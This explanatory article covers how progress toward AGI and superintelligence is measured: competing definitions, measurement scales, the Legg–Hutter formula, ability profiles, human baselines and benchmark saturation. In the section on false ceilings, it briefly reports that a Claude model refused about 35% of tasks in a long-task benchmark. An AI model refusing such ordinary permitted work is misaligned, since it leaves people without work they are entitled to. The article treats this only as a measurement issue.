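# How to assess progress toward superintelligence: metrics, milestones and the measurement of general capability

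## What is being assessed, and with what tools

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold, is AI roughly as capable as a single person across most of those tasks. No tool directly measures how far today's systems are from either, so researchers use partial measures, such as exam-style tests, the length of the tasks a system can complete, how accurately it predicts text, or the share of AI research done by AI. Claims that AI is nearing superintelligence, has stalled or has leapt ahead usually rest on one of these measures, and much of the disagreement comes from people relying on different ones.

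### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Almost all frontier models are large neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units. The connections between the units have adjustable strengths, called weights, and training changes these slightly whenever the model gets something wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes the stages of training.

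The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, which learns to predict what comes next. For a language model, the examples are mostly text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is unrefined. Researchers track progress through the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

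The next stage is post-training, most importantly reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, and training reinforces whatever produced the high-scoring outputs. The score can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, which works for mathematics and code because a computer can verify the result. RL also produced the "reasoning" models, which use extra computing power to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

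How much this stage contributes is visible in two OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to RL. Anyone watching pretraining loss alone would have seen almost no progress between them. (Whether 22 points is a lot depends on what a point is worth, which is a harder question than it looks.)

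Finally, developers wrap the model in software, known as scaffolding, that lets it browse the web, run code, keep notes and try again when something fails. A model that pursues a goal with such tools is an agent. With agents, it is less clear whether a test measures the model or the software around it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, favour testing the whole system with its tools, since developers often don't disclose the components and may not be able to separate them. They acknowledge that the same model then looks more intelligent inside better software. Two published scores for one model can therefore differ because the testers gave it different tools or more time.

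### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. That percentage means little on its own, because the questions could be easy, so researchers compare it with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks under stated conditions. When researchers built GPQA in late 2023, experts with PhDs scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves, and the best model scored 39%. By December 2024 o3 had reached about 88%, according to figures collected in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026).

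Comparisons with humans depend heavily on which humans are chosen. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that "human-level" can mean the level of the best human at a task, of a randomly chosen one, or of an average over everybody. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing the AI system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and are given the same instructions and tools. The system's result is then a percentile, the share of that sample it outperforms. On GPQA, such a baseline would presumably be far below the PhDs' 65%, and models would have passed it much earlier. Representative samples are also hard to get. Even PISA and TIMSS, the large international school tests, underrepresent the world's variation in education, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes, and a "human-level"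 mark based on them can be inaccurate.

The test conditions matter just as much. Margondai and colleagues describe a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 difficult published medical cases, on which 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists, and the experimenters did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues, which doctors normally do when a case is difficult. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, the best AI agents at the time scored about four times as high as human experts when the limit was two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

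Benchmark reports often omit these details. An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) covered 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test, and only one stated their screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, asks for roughly the minimum: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the conditions, and any important differences from the test the AI took. Without that information, a claim that a score is "superhuman" is hard to evaluate.

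### What kind of number a score is

If a model scores 40 one year and 80 the next, whether it has become twice as capable depends on the type of scale. In the standard example, 80°C is not twice as hot as 40°C because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

Rating days from 1 to 4 for cold, cool, warm and hot produces an ordinal scale. A day rated 4 is hotter than a day rated 3, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as big as the step from 3 to 4. Celsius is an interval scale because its steps are equal, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. But its zero is just the freezing point of water, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and the first is no longer double the second. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts from absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, so 200 K is twice as hot as 100 K.

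*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sorts AI measurements in the same way. The interval example below comes from item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together.

| Scale | Temperature | AI example | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Cold, cool, warm, hot | Place on a leaderboard | "A is better than B" |
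| Interval | Celsius | Ability score from an IRT model, if its units are truly equal | "The gain this year was bigger than last year's" |
| Ratio | Kelvin | Training time, energy use, number of weights | "Twice as much" |

Calling one system "twice as capable" as another requires a scale with a true zero, which nobody has established for capability. The claim that progress is "speeding up" requires only that the steps on the scale be equal, because it compares the sizes of gains.

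It is easy to misjudge whether progress is steady, slowing or accelerating, because the answer can depend on the scale used. Suppose a simple IRT model assigns abilities of 0, 1 and 2 to three AI models released a year apart. On this scale, progress looks steady. The same IRT model gives the probability of a correct answer to a question of difficulty zero as $p = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ is the ability, so the three AI models get such questions right 50%, 73% and 88% of the time. The gains are 23 points and then 15, so progress appears to be slowing. Expressed as odds, the same probabilities are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and progress appears to be accelerating. All three scales rank the AI models in the same order.

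*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) summarises a dispute among specialists about whether one of these descriptions deserves priority. Some researchers hold that a statement about odds is meaningful as it stands, since one student's odds of answering a class of questions can be double another's. Others reply that any rescaling which preserves the order of the abilities gives an equally valid model, so the units are a convenience. The second group seems right about the mathematics. Units can still be useful, but a claim of acceleration should state its units, and it is much more convincing if it also holds in other units. Doubling is clearer when the measure is time. If a model can handle tasks twice as long as before, the number of hours has doubled, though concluding that its ability has doubled requires a further argument.

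*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes a test that uses a language model as a reference machine to set the difficulty of each item. If the scale had a true zero, switching reference machines should change only the unit, as between kelvin and rankine (an absolute scale with Fahrenheit-sized degrees), and should not add an offset, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit. With ten AI systems, and two very weak ones set aside, the abilities measured under different reference machines correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, and the offsets were compatible with zero. The paper presents this as a side check rather than a result, which is appropriate for so few systems.

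Sometimes systems cannot even be ranked. Perrier notes that if one system is better than another at some tasks and worse at others, we cannot say which is more capable until we decide how much each task counts. Frontier models have this kind of uneven profile. Burnell and colleagues respond by dividing cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting a system's performance on each.

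### Score, ability, effect and distance

Much confusion about AI progress comes from sliding between four things, each of which can move while the others stay put.

A score is a model's result on a particular test on a particular day, and evaluators have to infer the model's ability from it. For example, SWE-bench asks models to fix real bugs in public software. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models given only the bug report can name the faulty file far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects, which suggests that they remember the benchmark's projects from training. If so, part of the score reflects memory, which won't help a user whose codebase the model hasn't seen.

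A system's effect on the world is also distinct from its test results. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for cases where systems do well in tests before release but less well in real use. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 work products from 44 occupations, shows how the gap arises. Professionals who graded the work blind rated the best 2025 model's output as at least equal to the human experts' in just under half of the tasks. Margondai and colleagues object to the common claim that models do such work a hundred times faster and more cheaply, because that figure leaves out the labour of specifying the task, checking the output and fitting it into a real workflow.

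AI's effects can also grow without any gain in ability, because AI gets cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if the best models didn't improve.

Distance to superintelligence is the hardest of the four to assess, since a distance requires two points on one scale. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence informally as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Benchmarks compare AI with individuals or small groups, so even if a model outscored every person in a baseline, its distance from superintelligence would still be unknown. Measuring inputs doesn't help much either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute",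 meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year hardware gets 1.5 times better value, spending grows 2.5 times and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies to a little over 11. But they say this could translate into linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between.

### Late 2026, and why the measurements matter now

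AI is improving so quickly that lists of its limits soon go out of date. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, most experts agreed that AI could not carry out multi-day projects independently or solve mathematical problems that need novel insight. Later that year, Genewein and colleagues listed AI runs that proved that a form of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time and produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing. They also listed runs that moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Robots, however, succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to a 2026 figure cited by Margondai and colleagues.

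Policy has begun to rely on these measurements. In September 2026 the White House and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. By November OpenAI's chief scientist was proposing common limits tied partly to pretraining loss, and Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving the company's own figures and some reservations. The type of scale matters here too. A fixed ceiling needs only a scale that orders models reliably, since the ceiling depends only on whether a model is above or below it, but a rule about how fast capability may rise needs a scale with equal steps.

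The term "superintelligence" can itself mislead. Alongside an AI accord with tech executives, President Trump issued an executive order that rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The phrase may now refer to an ordinary chatbot when it appears in a US government document.

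Someone who has to judge a claim about progress toward superintelligence in the usual sense can work in this order:

1. Fix the target: what would count as superintelligence, and compared with whom.
2. Read the benchmark score, including how close it is to the test's ceiling.
3. Check whether the score reflects what the system can do.
4. See whether an index built from many benchmarks agrees.
5. Compare other kinds of evidence: task length, text prediction, problems without known answers, milestones, and the speed of AI research.
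6. If there seems to be a jump, find out whether the systems changed or the measurement did.

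## Fixing the target: what would count as superintelligence

Two people who define superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks can still disagree about whether a given system qualifies, because the definition leaves several choices open. People make these choices differently, often without noticing.

People who define AGI may have different tasks in mind. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that this definition could miss artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which may have no well-defined economic value. Definitions also differ on whether a system must be able to control a body.

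They may also be comparing AI with different people or groups. A system could outperform the best individual and still fall short of a large research organisation. Tools and time affect the comparison too. On RE-Bench, the time limit determined whether AI agents or human experts scored higher.

A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. If they count as a single system, buying more chips can make that system more capable without making any individual copy smarter. Genewein and colleagues do count them together, and allow that one superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They extrapolate that another decade of growth at recent rates would multiply effective compute by ten billion, which could allow ten billion copies to run for every one running today.

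### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early and influential definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he concluded that such a machine could design better machines, and those could design still better ones, in an "intelligence explosion".

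Good compared the machine with individuals, but his conclusion seems to need a comparison with teams. Teams design modern computer chips, so a machine could outdo any individual engineer and still design chips more slowly than a chip company.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguished three forms that a superintelligence could take:

- **Speed:** it does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would get through a year of round-the-clock work in under nine hours.
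- **Collective:** it consists of many smaller intellects, organised so well that the whole far outperforms any existing mind or organisation.
- **Quality:** it is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals.

Advantages in speed, collective ability and quality need different tests. Testers can detect a speed advantage by timing work of equal quality. To detect a collective advantage, they have to let many copies cooperate, which most benchmarks don't do. Superior quality would show most clearly on problems that no number of people could solve, but it is unclear who could grade the answers.

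### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify systems by how well they perform and how general they are. Their grid has six levels of performance and two columns for generality. The entries below come from the January 2024 version.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online marketplaces that pass tasks to people |
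| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence: not yet achieved |

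From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question. A system's written English, for instance, is compared only with that of adults who can read and write the language. The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, so a system doesn't need a robot body, but it does need "metacognitive" abilities such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Levels depend on what a system could do, so one that could do a doctor's cognitive work would keep its level even if a law stopped hospitals from using it.

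People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI, and the grid helps show where their definitions differ. Two researchers argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGI. Morris and colleagues place that sense of the word at level 1, many existing definitions at level 2 and OpenAI's at level 4.

It is much less useful for classifying a particular system. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this would require a standardised set of tasks, which they don't provide. Generality also comes in degrees, which two columns can't show. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead uses a graded scale, on which one level requires a system to operate successfully across most human cognitive domains. The top row also has no upper limit, so a system slightly better than the best human at everything would share it with one that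 was vastly better.

### Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., June 2026) sets a much higher bar for superintelligence. It uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is level 2 on the grid. For superintelligence, it compares the system with groups.

Their superintelligence must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts. Each group works on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and cultural resources (such as textbooks) available in 2010. The system must also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", and must be able to do this on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity.

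For example, 30,000 experts working for ten years would put in 300,000 person-years, about what an entire specialised research field or a large corporation could manage. The AI system would have to produce something better in about a year.

The date is there because people with better tools and education can do more, so a system that outperforms today's experts might not outperform those of 2035. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues consider this clearly against the spirit of the term, and a group limited to ten years and 2010 technology couldn't build a superintelligence.

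The same problem affects ordinary human baselines. Burnell and colleagues want human participants to have the same tools as the AI system. That is fair when the tool is a calculator or a search engine, but professionals increasingly work with AI models. If the permitted tools include the model being tested, the test partly compares the model with itself. Anyone who claims that AI has passed "human level" should therefore state which tools the humans were allowed to use.

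Genewein and colleagues also consider an alternative called "human obsolescence", under which a system would count as superintelligent if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. They reject it because it may set the bar considerably higher, as people might keep contributing something to AI systems' work far into the superintelligent range. It also encourages the mistaken conclusion that people would have no role left, when they would still be needed to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

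The rejected definition has the advantage of being testable. An experimenter could run a system alone, run it again with human partners, and compare the results. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence fairly clearly, but evidence about whether a system meets their definition will always be indirect, because nobody can assemble 30,000 experts and take away everything invented since 2010.

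Their definitions of AGI and superintelligence also leave a large gap. A system at expert level on everything, but not above it, would fall between the two, and they give it no name. It would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in everything. Someone who reads that "superintelligence" is two years away should check whether the forecaster means this system, the grid's level 5, or the one that outperforms a whole research field.

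### A formula for intelligence

All of these definitions use humans as the measuring stick. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do without one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn that into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
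- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.
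- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, which is the weighted sum of its rewards.

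There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

Suppose there were only two tasks, one with $K = 3$ and one with $K = 10$. Their weights are $2^{-3} = 0.125$ and $2^{-10} \approx 0.00098$. Agent A gets a perfect 1.0 on the simple task and 0 on the complex one. Agent B gets 0.9 on the simple task and 1.0 on the complex one.

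$$\Upsilon(A) = 0.125 \times 1.0 + 0.00098 \times 0 = 0.125$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = 0.125 \times 0.9 + 0.00098 \times 1.0 \approx 0.1135$$

A comes out ahead, although it fails the complex task completely and B is good at both. The simple task has 128 times the weight, so a lead of less than one percentage point on it is enough to cancel total failure on the other. If "hard" means "complicated", hard tasks carry almost no weight. (There are far more complicated environments than simple ones, so an agent that mastered a whole class of them could still gain noticeably.)

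However, a task's complexity is not the same as its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with an extremely rich structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so it is complex but easy. A simple task can also be hard, such as proving a mathematical conjecture that takes one line to state and centuries to prove, and a task like that keeps a fairly high weight. Tasks that take a long description get almost no weight, and these probably include most professional work, such as running a hospital. This makes the weights awkward for judging whether AI can do what large organisations do.

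The formula is also impossible to calculate, which is a more basic problem, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice they test for many particular ones. Defining randomness as passing those tests would be worse, because someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

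That seems a fair defence of the definition, but anyone who wants a measurement still has to find an approximation. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of randomly generated environments, and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time and is therefore computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops such an approximation. Fifteen years later, developers still don't report the universal intelligence of frontier models.

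The length of the shortest program also depends on the language it is written in or, formally, on a "reference machine". Any such machine can simulate any other by running a translation program first, so changing machines changes $K$ by at most the length of the translator. But even a change of a few bits can reverse a ranking. If the complexities in the example were swapped on another machine, with 10 bits for the first task and 3 for the second, A would score about 0.001 and B about 0.126.

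Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. They also report that the order of the basic agents they analysed was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine, but concede that no elegant solution exists. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, say the choice of machine may matter in practice as well as in theory.

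*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the weights altogether. It supports tying intelligence to decision-making across many environments, but objects to the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, it is hard to see why $2^{-K}$ should be the right weight, and a different weighting could rank the same agents differently.

The formula does provide a continuous scale with an upper limit. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and plans for the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but real systems can in principle approach it. Genewein and colleagues use the formula loosely, to support the idea that intelligence doesn't stop at the human level. They can't use it to locate the boundary between AGI and superintelligence, because nobody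 knows where people fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter wonder whether the human score is even very high compared with those of some machine learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for processing the senses.

### Profiles of human abilities

Another approach is to test AI on each of the mental abilities that psychologists have found in people and report a profile of scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

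They divide cognition into ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and divide these again into narrower abilities with example tasks. For long-term memory storage, a tester might show the system a film one weekend and ask about the plot the next. A score of 100% would be AGI. Their results for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) were:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
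| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total in the bottom row depends on how the abilities are weighted, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is "57% of the way to AGI". If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain new information can be generally intelligent, however high its other scores are. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its performance. If they applied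 this analogy strictly, GPT-5's score would be close to zero. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they therefore recommend reporting the whole profile.

The March 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues does not give a total score. Eight of its ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

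Testers would give the system a broad set of cognitive tasks for each faculty, ideally tasks that have never been public and that a third party has checked. They would then plot its percentile on each faculty relative to the representative sample of adults. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work, so scoring above the median on all ten is a natural candidate for the AGI threshold.

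This is still a plan, which the paper illustrates with three hypothetical systems. The paper also notes large gaps in the available tests for four of the ten faculties (metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition). Because the profile uses percentiles, it can't show by how much a system outperforms everyone in the sample, so it is better suited to recognising AGI than superintelligence.

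Another worry about both lists is that psychologists designed the underlying tests for people. Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that using such tests means assuming the test-taker isn't a bundle of special-purpose programs for answering typical test questions. That assumption is safe for a person, or even an ape, but not for a computer. Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet the objection by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that testers can rephrase questions or write new ones. But testers must then grade by judgement, and two of them may arrive at different totals.

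Tools also complicate the profile. A model can make up for its lack of long-term memory by rereading a huge amount of text each time, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the underlying weakness and won't scale to work that needs weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the system with its built-in tools. The first approach is better for finding what the model lacks, and the second for predicting what it will do in use. The same product could fail a memory test under the first approach and pass it under the second.

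Frontier models have jagged profiles, a term that Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, apply to models that reach expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. How to judge such a model depends on how one combines its abilities. If AGI requires human-level performance on every ability, one serious gap is enough to fail, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the models Hendrycks and colleagues tested do fail. If the abilities are averaged, the same models are partway to AGI. If the question is whether AI has surpassed people at important intellectual work, a model's strongest abilities may matter more than its gaps.

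### A chess engine, AlphaFold and a frontier model

Stockfish, a chess program, plays better than any human, so on the Levels grid it is superhuman but narrow. A chess program scores very low on the Legg–Hutter measure because chess is one environment among infinitely many, with a small weight, and the program collects little reward in the others. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward. Most of Stockfish's profile on either list of human abilities would be blank.

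Genewein and colleagues' bar gives an odd result when applied to chess alone. The human group would have the technology of 2010, including chess engines already stronger than any grandmaster, so Stockfish would mostly be playing against earlier engines.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is also superhuman and narrow on the grid. Genewein and colleagues rule it out by name because it excels in only one domain. This is less intuitive because its results are so useful to science, but usefulness does not count extra under any of these definitions. A system that makes headlines for a superhuman scientific result may therefore be able to do almost nothing else.

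Breadth is much less of a problem for a frontier model of late 2026. Such models write software, prove theorems and answer questions in most academic subjects. Genewein and colleagues describe AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checked proofs. They consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI, and mention weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. On that view, the models reach level 5 of the grid in some areas but have not yet reached level 2 overall. Someone with a less demanding idea of "most cognitive tasks" could reasonably call them AGI already.

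Such a model is not a superintelligence under any of the definitions. The Navier–Stokes proof may well be more than specialists in that field would have managed in another ten years, but there are far fewer than tens of thousands of them and nobody coordinates their work. It is therefore uncertain whether the model outperforms the large, coordinated group in Genewein and colleagues' definition, even on this one problem. Their definition also requires the same superiority on virtually everything else.

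The Legg–Hutter measure adds little here. Besides the problem of calculating it, Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning procedure, so it should be compared with the method that trains a model rather than with the finished model.

Which results count as progress depends on the definition of superintelligence. Another famous proof would strengthen the case that AI surpasses people at mathematics, but it would not raise GPT-5's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, which tests only up to the level of a well-educated adult and already gives GPT-5 full marks for mathematics. A model that could remember and build on months of its own work would gain at most ten points on that list, but it would close the gap that most clearly keeps current systems from passing a test of every ability.

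## Reading a benchmark score, and what saturation shows

A benchmark score has a fixed minimum and maximum, and the same improvement in a model can raise the score by very different amounts depending on where the model starts. People who overlook this tend to announce a breakthrough when a score starts rising and a slowdown when it stops.

### The S-shaped curve

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits benchmark results to a logistic curve:

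$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha (C-D)}}$$

$C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is the slope, which sets how sharply the score responds to capability. The formula is the simple IRT model from earlier, applied to a whole benchmark instead of one question. If the slope is 1, equal steps in capability give these scores:

| Capability minus difficulty | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
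|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Gain in points | | 3 | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

The three models in the earlier example, released a year apart, scored 50, 73 and 88%. If ability kept rising by the same amount each year, the next two would score 95 and 98%. The yearly gain would fall from 23 points to 3 because few questions would be left to get right.

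The opposite happens near the floor, where steady progress looks like acceleration. A series of models that starts at 2% and improves by one step a year goes to 5, 12, 27 and then 50%. For the first year or two, it may look like there is no progress.

Epoch AI's data show both effects for a single model. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, practice papers for an American mathematics competition. GSM8K left almost no room for higher scores, and the competition papers were too hard to show a small improvement. GPT-4o scored 6% on the competition papers in May 2024, and o3 scored 84% in April 2025. In percentage points, the second gain was about 16 times the first.

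To see how many steps a gain represents, convert each score $p$ to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and subtract. GPT-4 to GPT-4o comes out at about 1.8 steps, and GPT-4o to o3 at about 4.4. Progress on this test did speed up, but by a factor of two or three instead of 16. The same conversion shows that going from 90% to 95% takes almost four times as much improvement as going from 50% to 55%. (The logistic scale is still a modelling choice, and the earlier warning about claims that hold in only one unit applies to it too.)

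The slope matters too. With a slope of 2, the same yearly steps from 50% give 88% and then 98%, so the benchmark saturates in two years instead of four. A test whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, so models go quite suddenly from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. How abruptly a benchmark saturates therefore depends partly on how much its designers varied the difficulty of the questions.

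### False ceilings

The formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. But if 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly is marked wrong on those questions and scores 95%. A real model that scores 93% then has two points left to gain rather than seven.

Errors in the key also make improvement look smaller. A model that halves its real mistakes, from 4% to 2%, raises its score only from 91.2% to 93.1%. A score of 97% on this test is suspect, since the model must have matched some of the faulty answers, perhaps because it had access to the key.

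Error rates like this are common. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, for years the standard test of general knowledge, contain errors. Refusals can also create a false ceiling. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. If evaluators count refusals as failures, the model can't score above about 65%, however able it is. That score is the wrong measure of capability, though it may be the right one for a customer, who would get the refusals too.

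### From launch to saturation

Researchers released MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, in 2020. GPT-3 scored about 44%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. By the start of 2025, frontier models scored above 90%. Since 6.5% of the questions are faulty, this left almost no room to measure further improvement.

MMLU's successor, MMLU-Pro, is harder, and comparing the two tests provides a small check on the logistic curve. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the scores of six models that took both. In raw percentages, each extra point on MMLU went with 1.3 extra points on MMLU-Pro. After the logistic conversion, the ratio was 0.98, close to the 1 expected if the tests differed only in difficulty. But six models is a very small sample, and Costa calculates that the comparison would reliably detect only departures of about 25%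 or more from that ratio.

Scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 88% a year later. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 94.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 93.0% on GPQA's Diamond subset, according to developers' figures collected by CodingFleet. That subset has 198 questions, so the two models differ by about three questions, which is too small a gap to justify choosing one over the other.

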